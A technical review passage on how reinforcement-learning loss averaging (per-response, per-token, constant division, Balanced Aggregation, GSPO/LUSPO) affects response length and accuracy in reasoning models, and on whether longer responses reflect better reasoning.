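A token limit differs from an explicit length penalty because tokens below the limit don't reduce the reward. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) had a model solve several problems within one fixed token budget, so a long answer to one problem left less room for the others. Responses became shorter and the reward rose throughout training. When either of two explicit length rewards was used instead, the model learned to write as little as possible and accuracy fell to zero. A budget can therefore shorten responses without a length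 penalty, though not every length penalty is harmful, since DAPO's much milder one was not.

A discount factor below 1 penalizes length more directly. At $\gamma=0.999$, if an approach that takes 400 tokens succeeds half the time, one that takes 800 tokens must succeed about 75% of the time to earn the same expected discounted reward. This is consistent with Hu and colleagues seeing shorter responses with discounting, though they give no figures. Their choice of $\gamma=1$ removed this pressure toward short responses without adding pressure toward long ones.

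### Length pressure from PPO's advantage estimates

In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) argue that PPO lengthens responses when most answers are wrong and shortens them when most are right. In their account, a model may start writing more because its answers are wrong, and the reward then reinforces the longer attempts that happen to succeed.

Their derivation starts from generalized advantage estimation with $\gamma=1$ and $\lambda$ below 1. Let $D=r-V(s_{T-1})$ be the gap between the final reward and the value model's last prediction. The last token gets the full gap, the one before it $\lambda D$, the one before that $\lambda^2D$, and so on. For a long response these add up to about $D/(1-\lambda)$, whatever its length. PPO code often averages the loss over the response's $T$ tokens, which gives

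$$L_{\text{avg}}\propto-\frac{D}{T(1-\lambda)}+O\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{1-\lambda}\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest error between successive value predictions before the last token. With $\lambda=0.95$ and $D=-0.5$, the main term is 0.01 for a wrong response of 1,000 tokens and 0.005 for one of 2,000. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favors longer wrong responses and, by the same reasoning, shorter right ones.

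The derivation has weak points. Even if $\epsilon$ is as small as 0.001, the error term can reach the order of 0.02, larger than the main term in this example. The theorem also assumes that $D$ has the same sign as the reward. A value model that has learned to predict −0.5 on a hopeless problem would make $D$ zero and remove the pressure.

A lower loss alone doesn't show which way training will move the model, because the direction depends on the weight given to each token, and the total can hide those weights. At $\lambda=1$, for example, the main term is $-D$ at every length, but averaging still gives each token of a long wrong response a smaller penalty than each token of a short one.

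Fatemi and colleagues' experiment is more informative than their theory. They applied PPO to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on R1's written reasoning, using four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every response earned −0.5. Responses grew longer and the loss fell. The falling loss proves little, because the formula gives longer wrong responses a lower loss regardless of why they are longer. But because the reward was constant, its covariance with length was zero, so the growth must have come from some other part of the training procedure.

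The model was also trained with GRPO on four unsolvable olympiad problems. All the advantages were zero, which left only the KL penalty, and the shortest responses fell below 80 tokens. So length can increase or decrease even when every response gets the same reward.

Both algorithms shortened responses on problems that the model sometimes solved. Fatemi and colleagues used three sets of four AIME problems, with average success rates of 37.5%, 25% and 16% before training. Accuracy rose and length fell on all three. This follows from the covariance argument if the model's wrong responses to each problem were longer than its right ones. Across all of AIME 2024, wrong responses averaged 14,269 tokens and right ones 7,462, but that comparison pools problems of different difficulty.

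One proposal is to train on hard problems first and then on a few that the model can sometimes solve. After PPO training on only eight MATH problems, the model's average length over four benchmarks fell from 6,848 tokens to 3,119. Average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%, but only because of a large gain on science and engineering questions. Accuracy fell by 1.2 to 3.2 points on the three mathematics benchmarks.

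These models already wrote thousands of tokens per response, so they had much more to cut than a base model does. The theory also doesn't explain the growth in Open-Reasoner-Zero, where Hu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 and the main term no longer depends on length. Fatemi and colleagues advise against that setting because it lets errors in the value model accumulate over long responses, and they expect it to make training unstable and possibly favor short answers. Hu and colleagues, however, found training steadier at that setting, possibly because their much larger set of problems made their value model more accurate.

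## Whether length growth depends on how the loss is averaged

The covariance between length and reward predicts the direction of length change only when every token has equal weight in the loss. Many training programs use other weights, and comparisons of different weightings have produced conflicting results. Liu and colleagues attribute part of the growth in length to per-response averaging, but Tang and colleagues found that it kept length flat and that equal token weights made length grow. Both results are possible because the effect of per-response averaging depends on both the average lengths of right and wrong responses and how widely those lengths vary.

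### Three averaging rules

Let $u_{i,t}$ be the clipped term that token $t$ of response $i$ contributes to GRPO's objective. The three rules sum the same terms but divide them by different amounts. The table compares the rules on a group with two right answers of 400 tokens each and two wrong answers of 100 and 900 tokens. Half the answers are right, so the advantages are +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. The constant $C$ is 1,000, and the weights are in ten-thousandths.

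| Rule | Objective for one group | Token in a right answer (400) | Token in the short wrong answer (100) | Token in the long wrong answer (900) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Per-response averaging | $\frac{1}{G}\sum_i\frac{1}{\lvert o_i\rvert}\sum_t u_{i,t}$ | +6.3 | −25.0 | −2.8 |
| Per-token averaging | $\frac{1}{\sum_i\lvert o_i\rvert}\sum_i\sum_t u_{i,t}$ | +5.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Constant division | $\frac{1}{GC}\sum_i\sum_t u_{i,t}$ | +2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |

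If one wrong answer is nine times as long as another, per-response averaging gives both the same total weight, so each token of the short answer counts nine times as much as each token of the long one. Per-token averaging and dividing by a constant give every token in the group equal weight, so the long answer counts nine times as much in total.

Within this group, per-token averaging and constant division differ only by an overall factor, but they differ more between questions. The objectives as written in DAPO and *SimpleRL-Zoo* divide by each group's token count, so a token in a 4,000-token response to a hard question has about a twentieth the weight of a token in a 200-token response to an easy one. Constant division gives both tokens the same weight, as does code that divides by the token count of the whole batch.

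Only constant division follows the gradient of average reward exactly. Per-token averaging comes close, but its divisor depends on the sampled responses, so an unusually long response slightly weakens the update for its whole group. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), however, Dr. GRPO, which uses constant division, reduces bias but increases gradient variance.

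### The conflicting comparisons

In Liu and colleagues' runs, Dr. GRPO limited the late growth in length seen under GRPO, mainly by keeping wrong answers shorter. Yu and colleagues had reached a similar diagnosis in *DAPO*. They argued that under per-response averaging, a model learns too little from good long responses and is barely penalized for long responses full of gibberish and repetition. Length and entropy rose under per-response averaging in a way they considered unhealthy. Switching to per-token averaging made the growth steadier but added only one point of accuracy on AIME 2024.

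Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, failed to replicate the results of a published method for shortening responses, which samples 16 responses to each question and trains on only the 8 shortest. In both models they tested, responses grew longer than in a DAPO run without a length penalty. They suspect that discarding long responses also discarded the penalties on long wrong answers. Per-response averaging only weakens those penalties, so this method resembles an extreme version of the bias that Liu and colleagues describe.

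*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a guide to training on one or a few GPUs, also credits Dr. GRPO with finding and removing a length-inflation bias.

Tang and colleagues got the opposite result when they compared two losses during the first stage of reinforcement learning on their 104B model. Responses grew much longer under what they call a token-level loss and stayed about the same length under per-response averaging. Their token-level loss is a sum with no divisor, so it is equivalent to dividing by a constant with a different step size. Their method divides advantages by the standard deviation in both cases, so the ablation changes only the length division, whereas the comparison between GRPO and Dr. GRPO changed both divisions.

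A plain sum of the token losses favors length only where the correctness reward already does. One proposed explanation for the growth is that longer correct responses accumulate a stronger training signal under this sum, but longer wrong responses also accumulate a stronger penalty.

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, most models' responses grew longer during training, which didn't use per-response averaging. The paper's objective, described as "token-level, length-rectified" GRPO, keeps the division by the standard deviation. These runs don't settle the conflict because the same models weren't also trained with per-response averaging, so we can't tell whether it would have increased or reduced the growth.

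### When per-response averaging lengthens responses

The idealized learner from the covariance argument can accommodate both findings. It adjusts the probability of each complete response freely. Under per-response averaging, the signal for a response is its reward minus the average reward, divided by its length:

$$f(o)=\frac{R(o)-\bar R}{|o|}.$$

A response becomes more likely if its signal is above the average signal. Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, writes the update in this form, which for a small step of size $\eta$ is

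$$\Delta\pi(o)\approx\eta\,\pi(o)\,\bigl(f(o)-\mathbb{E}[f]\bigr).$$

Multiplying by length and summing over responses gives the change in expected length:

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}|o|\approx\eta\,\Bigl(\mathbb{E}[R-\bar R]-\mathbb{E}|o|\;\mathbb{E}[f]\Bigr).$$

The first term is zero because rewards average to $\bar R$. With a 1/0 reward, let $p$ be the share of right responses, $m_c$ the mean of $1/|o|$ among right responses and $m_w$ the mean among wrong ones. The second term then gives

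$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}|o|\approx\eta\;\mathbb{E}|o|\;p(1-p)\,(m_w-m_c).$$

Averaging the loss within each response lengthens responses when the mean of 1/length is higher among wrong responses than among right ones. Weighting all tokens equally lengthens them when the mean length is higher among right responses than among wrong ones.

These two conditions can give opposite results. Suppose half of a model's responses to a question are right, and each of those is 400 tokens long. Of the wrong responses, half are 100 tokens long and half are 900. Wrong responses average 500 tokens, so weighting all tokens equally shortens responses. But the mean of 1/length is about 0.0056 for wrong responses and 0.0025 for right ones, so per-response averaging lengthens them.

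Per-response averaging penalizes the 100-token wrong answers so heavily that they lose a lot of probability to the other responses. Most of it goes to the right answers, but the 900-token wrong answers also become slightly more likely. With equal token weights, both kinds of wrong answer lose the same proportion of their probability.

Dividing each response's loss by its length favors longer wrong answers and shorter right ones. Comparing the mean of one over length for wrong and right responses shows which pressure is stronger. The shortest responses largely determine these means, so per-response averaging will tend to make a model's responses longer if its shortest ones are mostly hasty wrong guesses, and shorter if they are mostly quick correct solutions.

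#### A model with a single stopping probability

A real network can't adjust every response independently, so it helps to check the condition on a very different learner. Suppose a model can change only one number, the probability $h$ of stopping after each token. A response of $|o_i|$ tokens continues $|o_i|-1$ times and stops once. If $w_i$ is the weight on each of its tokens, the gradient for the log-odds of stopping is

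$$\sum_i w_i\hat A_i\bigl[(1-h)-h(|o_i|-1)\bigr]=\sum_i w_i\hat A_i\,(1-h|o_i|).$$

The advantages in a group sum to zero, so with equal weights the gradient reduces to $-h\sum_i\hat A_i|o_i|$ times a constant. Stopping then becomes less likely when correct responses are longer on average than wrong ones. With $w_i=1/|o_i|$, the gradient reduces to $\sum_i\hat A_i/|o_i|$, and stopping becomes less likely when the mean of $1/|o_i|$ is higher among wrong responses. These are the same two conditions, even though this model controls almost nothing about its output.

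*Cliff* (2026) derives the equal-weight condition from a similar count of tokens. It concludes that GRPO lengthens responses only when correct responses are longer than incorrect ones, and that a model therefore can't exploit the reward through length alone. This conclusion holds when every token in a group has the same weight. The original GRPO divides each response's loss by its length, so it can lengthen responses even when the correct ones are shorter.

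### What this leaves unexplained in Ring-Zero

The same algebra can reproduce the Ring-Zero result, but only with an unusual distribution of lengths. Suppose half of the correct responses take 100 tokens and half take 900, while every wrong response takes 180. Correct responses then average 500 tokens, compared with 180 for wrong ones, so weighting all tokens equally strongly favors length. The mean of one over length is 1/180 for both correct and wrong responses, so per-response averaging leaves length unchanged.

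If all right responses to a question had one length and all wrong responses another, the two rules would always push length in the same direction. The example works only if the right responses vary in length more than the wrong ones. Tang and colleagues don't report the lengths of right and wrong responses to the same question, so we can't check whether their model had this pattern. Even if it did, length would stay flat only if the two mean lengths stayed nearly equal throughout training, which would be very unlikely.

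Another explanation is that the losses weight questions differently. Under a plain sum over tokens, a hard question with 4,000-token responses contributes 20 times as many equally weighted terms as an easy question with 200-token responses. Per-response averaging removes this difference. If longer reasoning helps mainly on hard questions, a plain sum will reinforce it more strongly than per-response averaging, and more of it will carry over to easy questions, as in length inertia.

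The KL penalty could also have helped keep length near its starting point in the per-response run. Tang and colleagues used a small penalty during this stage and summed it over tokens. If they divided only the reward part of the loss by response length, the penalty would have become thousands of times stronger relative to the reward. This explanation fails if they also divided the penalty, and they don't specify whether they did.

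The idealized update also describes only the first step after sampling. In their early training, Tang and colleagues sampled responses in batches of 512 and split each batch into pieces of 32, which allows 16 updates before the model generates new responses. When Nohara and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the same batch sizes, response length and validation scores both began to fall. When they instead used one update per batch of 64 questions, length rose throughout training and scores stayed stable. In the first run, they also measured a growing gap between the token probabilities computed by the generating program and those computed by the training program. The result of comparing averaging rules may therefore depend on how many updates the model has had since it generated the responses.

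### GSPO and LUSPO

Tang and colleagues compared several algorithms as well, and GSPO produced little growth in length. They attribute this to its sample-level loss. GSPO replaces the separate token ratios with their geometric mean,

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(o_i\mid q)}\right)^{1/|o_i|}.$$

The objective contains no average over tokens, but the exponent brings the length division back. Differentiating $s_i$ gives

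$$\nabla_\theta s_i=s_i\,\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t}),$$

so each token's weight again depends on the length of its response.

Liu, Yin and colleagues, who are not the Dr. GRPO group, argue that clipping makes the length bias stronger in GSPO than in GRPO. GSPO clips whole responses, which removes many more tokens from the update than GRPO's clipping of individual tokens. Their clipping range is 0.998 to 1.0025. Wrong responses reach the lower bound sooner than right responses reach the upper one, so more wrong responses drop out. The remaining update comes mostly from right responses, and dividing by length favors the short ones among them.

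In the earlier example, right responses had 400 tokens, wrong ones had 100 or 900, and per-response averaging lengthened responses. If clipping removes every wrong response from the update, only the right ones become more likely. Those are shorter than the 450-token average, so the average length falls instead.

Liu, Yin and colleagues trained the image-and-text model Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct once with GRPO and once with GSPO, changing only the loss. Its responses grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. This fits their explanation, but they don't report how many right and wrong responses clipping removed, so they have only inferred that it removed more of one kind than the other.

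Their remedy, Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization (LUSPO), multiplies each response's term by the response's length, which cancels the division by length. The table compares LUSPO with GSPO on two text models. The averages cover four mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-7B-Base, and AIME 2024 and 2025 for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct.

| Model | Average tokens, GSPO | Average tokens, LUSPO | Average accuracy, GSPO (%) | Average accuracy, LUSPO (%) |
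|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 | 3,940 | 37.3 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 | 11,014 | 68.0 | 80.0 |

Removing the length division made responses 51% longer in the first model and 63% longer in the second. This agrees with Ring-Zero and is the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found for GRPO. The Qwen2.5-7B-Base run starts from a base model, although its reward includes format and length terms. The result may not apply to GRPO. If clipping removes mostly wrong responses, GSPO loses the penalties through which per-response averaging is supposed to lengthen responses, but still favors short correct answers.

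### Uneven lengths and Balanced Aggregation

If the effect of per-response averaging depends on how much response lengths vary, it should also depend heavily on the starting model. Nohara and colleagues measured this variation during the first ten training steps, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). Among responses to the same question, it was 1.10 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 0.45 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from R1's long reasoning. Between questions, the two models varied about equally, at 0.45 and 0.50.

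Training with per-response averaging was unstable on the base model but stable on the distilled one. Nohara and colleagues argue that when responses in a group differ greatly in length, their tokens get very different weights, which makes the updates erratic. On the base model, per-response averaging also made wrong responses much longer than right ones. They interpret this as a sign that long wrong answers were penalized too weakly, as Liu and colleagues would predict.

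This suggests that the choice of averaging rule affects zero RL more than later training, because base models often mix very short responses with rambling ones. But two models are too few to establish this, and they differ in much more than the spread of their response lengths.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, see faults in both per-response and per-token averaging. Their objection to per-token averaging is that it lets length alter the balance between right and wrong answers. Let $\bar T_+$ and $\bar T_-$ be the average lengths of right and wrong responses in a group, and $\bar\delta_+$ and $\bar\delta_-$ the average token terms in each after factoring out the advantage. Then

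$$J_{\text{token}}\propto\bar T_+\,\bar\delta_+-\bar T_-\,\bar\delta_-.$$

When the loss is averaged over all tokens, and wrong answers are twice as long as right ones, the penalties get twice the weight of the rewards. Huang and colleagues call this sign-length coupling. Per-response averaging avoids it but gives less weight to each token in a long response.

Balanced Aggregation averages over tokens separately for right and wrong answers, then combines the averages according to the number of responses in each set. With $k$ right answers out of $G$, the objective is

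$$J_{\text{BA}}=\frac{k}{G}\,\mathcal L_{+}+\frac{G-k}{G}\,\mathcal L_{-},$$

where $\mathcal L_+$ is the average token term over all right answers and $\mathcal L_-$ the average over all wrong ones. In the four-response group from the first table, each token in a right answer would have a weight of +6.3 ten-thousandths, and each token in either wrong answer −5.0. The short and long wrong answers have equal token weights again, and the rewards and penalties have equal totals.

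Under the idealized update, this rule lengthens responses exactly when correct responses are longer on average than incorrect ones. It therefore changes length in the same direction as dividing the loss by a constant, and avoids the reversal that a few very short responses can cause under per-response averaging.

The argument against per-token averaging is weaker than it looks. Dividing the loss by a constant couples the sign of the advantage to response length in the same way, even though that method follows the gradient of average reward.

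Huang and colleagues also point to the value of the loss during training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It stayed well above zero under per-token averaging and close to zero under the other two rules. But when the policy hasn't changed since sampling, the value of the per-token loss is

$$-\frac{\sum_i\hat A_i|o_i|}{\sum_i|o_i|}.$$

The drift is positive whenever wrong answers are longer than right ones, except under per-response averaging and Balanced Aggregation, where it is always zero because advantages sum to zero. A positive drift therefore confirms that wrong answers were longer, but it doesn't show that the update pointed in the wrong direction.

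Their accuracy results are more informative. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-1.7B for 500 steps on each of two sets of mathematics problems, DAPO-17k and Polaris, with 16 responses per question. The table gives peak and last-step accuracy, averaged over six reasoning and coding benchmarks.

| Training set and model | Per-response: peak / last (%) | Per-token: peak / last (%) | Balanced: peak / last (%) |
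|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DAPO-17k, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.8 / 34.5 | 36.0 / 33.6 | 36.3 / 34.2 |
| DAPO-17k, Qwen3-1.7B | 49.5 / 44.8 | 48.8 / 43.6 | 49.3 / 47.0 |
| Polaris, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.1 / 31.7 | 35.4 / 32.9 | 34.2 / 33.2 |
| Polaris, Qwen3-1.7B | 48.1 / 46.1 | 48.4 / 43.5 | 48.8 / 46.4 |

In all four settings, accuracy fell furthest from its peak under per-token averaging. Balanced Aggregation had the best final accuracy in three of them, though its lead was sometimes only 0.3 points. These results don't contradict the derivation, because an update can follow the right gradient on average and still be unstable in practice.

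Huang and colleagues conclude that per-token averaging suits Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose response lengths vary more, and that per-response averaging suits Qwen3-1.7B, where wrong answers exceed right ones by a wider margin. This holds in six of the table's eight comparisons. The exceptions are the last step for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO-17k and the peak for Qwen3-1.7B on Polaris. The conclusion about length variation agrees with Nohara and colleagues, who found per-response averaging least reliable where lengths varied most.

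### Whether a biased update still improves accuracy

For the idealized learner, following the gradient of average reward changes expected length by the covariance between length and reward. That covariance isn't zero whenever right and wrong responses to a question differ in average length. In that case, no averaging rule can both follow the gradient and leave expected length unchanged.

Ding and colleagues (2026) studied this conflict between a correct gradient and neutrality about length for different classes of policy. Schwab notes that their analysis relies on explicit realizability assumptions, which concern what a policy can represent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. For example, if a policy could write only responses of one fixed length, every update would be neutral about length and the conflict would disappear. A language model can change both the length and the accuracy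 of its responses, but its parameters link the two in ways that no simple policy class captures.

Schwab adds that an update can differ from the gradient and still raise accuracy. The analysis covers methods that sample one response per question and use the batch's average reward as the baseline, but the simplest cases involve a single question and apply to per-response averaging more generally. If all right responses have the same length and all wrong responses have the same length, the update after dividing by length always raises accuracy, even if right and wrong responses differ greatly in length. Dividing by length can lower accuracy only if length varies among the right responses or among the wrong ones.

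One of Schwab's examples has three possible responses. A wrong answer of 100 tokens has a probability of 10%, a right answer of one token also has 10%, and a right answer of 100 tokens has 80%. Dividing by length reinforces each token of the short right answer 100 times as strongly as each token of the long one. An ordinary gradient step then makes the short right answer more likely and the long right answer less likely. The wrong answer also gains a little probability, so accuracy falls. At these starting probabilities, accuracy falls only if the other responses are more than about 33 times as long as the short right answer. Differences that large within one group are probably rare in mathematics, except when a model sometimes answers without any reasoning.

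The idealized learner avoids the problem. When a model can adjust every response independently and each response is always right or always wrong, the change in accuracy on a single question is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(R-\bar R)^2}{|o|}\right],$$

which can't be negative. Per-response averaging can therefore lengthen this learner's responses while still making it more accurate, as it does in the example with answers of 100, 400 and 900 tokens. The guarantee fails once a policy has too few parameters to move its responses independently. Schwab gives a one-parameter version of the three-response example in which even the natural-gradient step lowers accuracy.

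In Schwab's simulation of a branching process, training with the length division lowered the average reward at first, but the reward then recovered and exceeded that of training without it. A single training step that lowers the average reward is therefore weak evidence about the final model.

During a real run, researchers could use a statistic derived by Schwab to estimate whether the length-divided update will immediately raise average reward. The statistic requires at least three independently sampled responses to separately drawn questions, because the three factors in each term have to come from different responses. In the three-response example, a simpler estimate that reuses the same responses has the wrong sign on average for every batch size from 2 to 49.

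## Whether the added tokens are better reasoning

When a model's responses grow longer and more accurate during training, it may have learned to reason at greater length or only to write more. To investigate which, researchers have looked at how responses end, how long correct and incorrect responses are, and what the text contains.

### Truncated and finished responses

Average length includes both responses that end on their own and responses that hit the token limit. Suppose finished responses average 600 tokens and the limit is 8,000. If the truncation rate rises from 2% to 10%, the overall average rises from 748 tokens to 1,340, even though finished responses still average 600. *SimpleRL-Zoo* therefore tracked the two kinds of response separately.

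Truncation stayed below 5% in most of its models, so text that ran on until it was cut off can't explain why their responses grew longer. The exception was Mistral-7B, whose gibberish often hit the limit and whose finished responses fluctuated in length.

These two measures can show that a run is collapsing, but they can't detect padding. A response that solves a problem in 300 tokens and then restates the solution three times still counts as finished. The mean length of finished responses can also fall while the model is writing more, because responses that grow past the length limit are excluded from the average.

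### Right and wrong answers

The table gives all the mean response lengths, in characters, that Liu and colleagues measured for DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero. It excludes truncated responses.

| Response | DeepSeek-V3-Base | R1-Zero | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 |
| Incorrect | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 |
| No properly formatted answer | 881 | 7,870 | 8.9 |

In both models, wrong answers are about two-thirds longer than right ones. Liu and colleagues suspect that this gap comes from question difficulty, since hard questions need longer responses and the models also get them wrong more often.

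To compare responses to the same question, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, sampled 16 responses to each question from ten finished reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They subtracted each question's average length and correctness from those of its responses, then correlated the two sets of differences. In most of the models, shorter responses were more often correct, especially on the harder mathematics questions. On easier ones the results were mixed, and some DeepSeek models did better with longer responses.

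Feng and colleagues also had a language model mark the passages that check, restate or undo earlier steps. Responses with a larger share of such text were usually less accurate, though Claude showed the opposite pattern in mathematics. The best predictor of accuracy was the share of steps in branches the model later abandoned. When the researchers removed failed branches from wrong responses, accuracy rose substantially, so a failed branch seems to harm the reasoning that follows it as well as adding length.

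These results mean that, for a given question, a longer response is not usually a better one. They don't show that training made responses longer for bad reasons. A difficult stretch in one attempt can cause both a long response and a wrong answer, and these models had already finished training, which for most of them went beyond zero RL.

### Counting reflective words

The easiest way to examine the content of responses is to count words such as "wait" and "recheck", but these counts tend to rise with length. If a word appears at random once every 2,000 tokens on average, about 22% of 500-token responses and 86% of 4,000-token responses will contain it. The share of "reflective" responses can therefore almost quadruple even if the model uses the word at the same rate.

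Hu and colleagues counted responses containing "wait", "recheck", "retry", "alternatively" or "however". Throughout training, correct responses with one of these words were longer than the average response, which they interpret as the model using more thinking time to reach correct answers. But chance alone would produce such a gap, because longer responses have more opportunities to include one of the words. In the example above, if half the responses have 500 tokens and half have 4,000, the average is 2,250, while responses that contain the word average about 3,290. It would be fairer to compare correct responses containing these words with wrong responses of similar length to the same questions.

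Hu and colleagues also read outputs from before and after the jump at step 680 and found more pronounced reflection afterward. This is better evidence than the length comparison, although it depends on the researchers' impressions.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), the counts of "rethink", "recheck" and "recalculate" rose and fell with response length. They rose late in training on a single problem, when the model began to write longer responses, and fell slightly in a run on about 1,200 problems, where responses became shorter. Dividing the counts by the number of tokens would remove the effect of length but leave other problems.

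The measured amount of reflection depends heavily on which keywords are counted. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports that "wait" accounted for about 97% of the reflections its keyword list found in DeepSeek-R1 outputs. *DeepSeek-R1* also identifies R1-Zero's "aha moment" by a sudden increase in that word. Liu and colleagues left "wait" off their list because it produced too many false positives.

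Even their stricter list produced false matches. One response contained "check again" only because it was describing a search in which the solver tries one value after another. A single list also can't be used to compare model families fairly, because they use different phrases. Llama models often wrote "think again", while "re-evaluate" was common in Qwen2.5 and absent from the DeepSeek models.

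Counting reflective words also misses a lot of checking. When *SimpleRL-Zoo* trained DeepSeek-Math-7B, the share of responses with any of seven such words stayed low and nearly flat, but a language model used to review the same responses found much more verification and backtracking. In one case, the model recalculated a dot product before using it, with no wording that marked the step as a check. A flat count of reflective words is therefore poor evidence that reasoning hasn't changed.

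### Judged behaviours

For its main analysis, *SimpleRL-Zoo* used GPT-4o to identify four behaviours in responses to olympiad problems, and tracked the share of responses that showed each one. Verification means checking an intermediate result, and backtracking means abandoning a method after finding an error. Subgoal setting means splitting a problem into smaller steps, and enumeration means working through all possible cases.

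| Base model | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B and 1.5B | Subgoal setting rose four- to fivefold, with some growth in verification and enumeration |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | Verification and enumeration rose three- to fourfold |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Verification and backtracking rose from near 0 to about 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B and 32B | Little change from a high starting level |
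| Mistral-7B | Low throughout |

Mistral-Small-24B is the strongest evidence that the added tokens are better reasoning. The length of its finished responses, the reasoning behaviours and its accuracy all rose together. In one example, the trained model substituted its first solution back into the original expression, found that it failed a condition and tried another possibility, which was right. The paper's description of the model's initial verification rate as "near 0" may be a little loose, because the paper also includes the model among those whose verification rose three- to fourfold, and a fourfold rise to 50% would start from about 12%.

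Fine-tuning the same model on short worked solutions before reinforcement learning lowered its accuracy, its output length, and the peak levels of verification, backtracking and enumeration. Accuracy, length and these behaviors again changed together, which makes it less likely that GPT-4o was simply responding to longer text.

The judge may still overcount checks, though, because a longer response has more places where it might find one, and the prompt told GPT-4o to "actively identify and emphasize" beneficial behaviours. Liu and colleagues found that a smaller judge, GPT-4o-mini, labelled a direct solution as reflective. To guard against such errors, they counted a reflection only when the judge and the keyword list agreed, which misses checks that use none of the listed words.

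The Qwen2.5-7B and 32B results are harder to interpret. Their responses grew longer and their accuracy rose by about 15 points, but the measured reasoning behaviours hardly changed. *SimpleRL-Zoo* concludes that these models already reasoned well and gained from slightly more thinking time. However, the measure records only whether a behaviour occurs at least once in a response. If most responses already contain one check, a model that learns to make three will score the same. The result still shows that responses can grow longer without new kinds of reasoning.

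### Whether reflection improves the answer

Even if a judge finds a check in a response, the check may not have helped. To test whether reflection improves accuracy, Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero reflected at least once in eight attempts and sampled 100 more responses to each. For each question, they compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate than the others.

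This is roughly what we would expect if reflection made no difference on average, but it could also hide a benefit. If the model reflects mostly in attempts that have started to go wrong, reflection could correct some of them and attempts with reflection could still be no more accurate overall than those without it. Liu and colleagues add that reflection might help exploration during training even if it does little for the finished model.

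d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, studied changes of strategy partway through a response. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with GRPO and used GPT-4o to label more than a million responses from many points in training. Only about 6.3% contained such a shift, and shifts did not become more common as training went on.

The paper's headline comparison for the 1.5B Qwen model is 2.6% accuracy with a shift and 16.4% without one. This greatly exaggerates the effect, because more than 80% of the shifts came from sliding-block puzzles that the model almost never solved. On mathematics alone, accuracy was 14.4% with a shift and 32.7% without. Comparing responses to the same problem and adjusting for sampling temperature reduces that gap from about 18 points to 8. Responses with a shift were still less accurate, but more than half of the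 raw gap came from other differences.

The training was also modest, raising this model's accuracy on mathematics only from 31% to 35%, so the study provides little evidence about runs as long as R1-Zero's. The detector requires an explicit verbal cue, so it misses silent changes of approach. For DeepSeek-R1, the paper reports a shift rate of at most 0.25% in one analysis and about 5% in another, which suggests that the estimates are fragile.

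A second experiment suggests that prompting a model to reconsider can help, even though spontaneous shifts don't. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro ran the model again with such a prompt, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. About twice as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. A second pass with a neutral prompt would have shown how much of this gain came from having another attempt.

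In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured what models gain by continuing after they reach an answer. They marked each possible final answer in the responses of eight reasoning models. More than 90% of the passages after the first answer confirmed the previous answer, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. Text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy.

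Much of the visible double-checking in finished models therefore contributes little. The models also reconsidered more often on easy problems than on hard ones, roughly as length inertia would predict. But the method counts everything before the first complete answer as ordinary reasoning, so it can't measure checks that catch an error halfway through a derivation. A model that learns to make those checks would get more first answers right, so its later reflection would look even less useful.

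Kang and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned two instruction-tuned models on written reasoning with different amounts of reflection. With the same total number of training tokens, accuracy was about 4 points higher after training on the data with the most reflection than on the data with the least. Nearly all of the gain came from better first answers. The models were trained by imitation, not reinforcement learning, but the result shows that text that rarely corrects an answer can still be useful for training.

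### Accuracy at different lengths

A more direct approach is to train models to different lengths and compare their accuracy. Nohara and colleagues did this by varying the strength of a length penalty while keeping the rest of the training setup nearly the same. Their case closest to zero RL is Qwen3-4B-Base, which averaged more than 12,000 tokens on AIME 2024 and scored 19.5% when trained without a length penalty. The best penalized version averaged about 6,600 tokens and scored 24.7%.

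Accuracy often rose with response length up to a point and then leveled off or fell. A distilled 1.5B model showed this pattern on four mathematics benchmarks and on programming tasks. Doubling the evaluation limit to 64,000 tokens didn't remove the pattern, so the versions with the longest responses weren't failing because they ran out of tokens.

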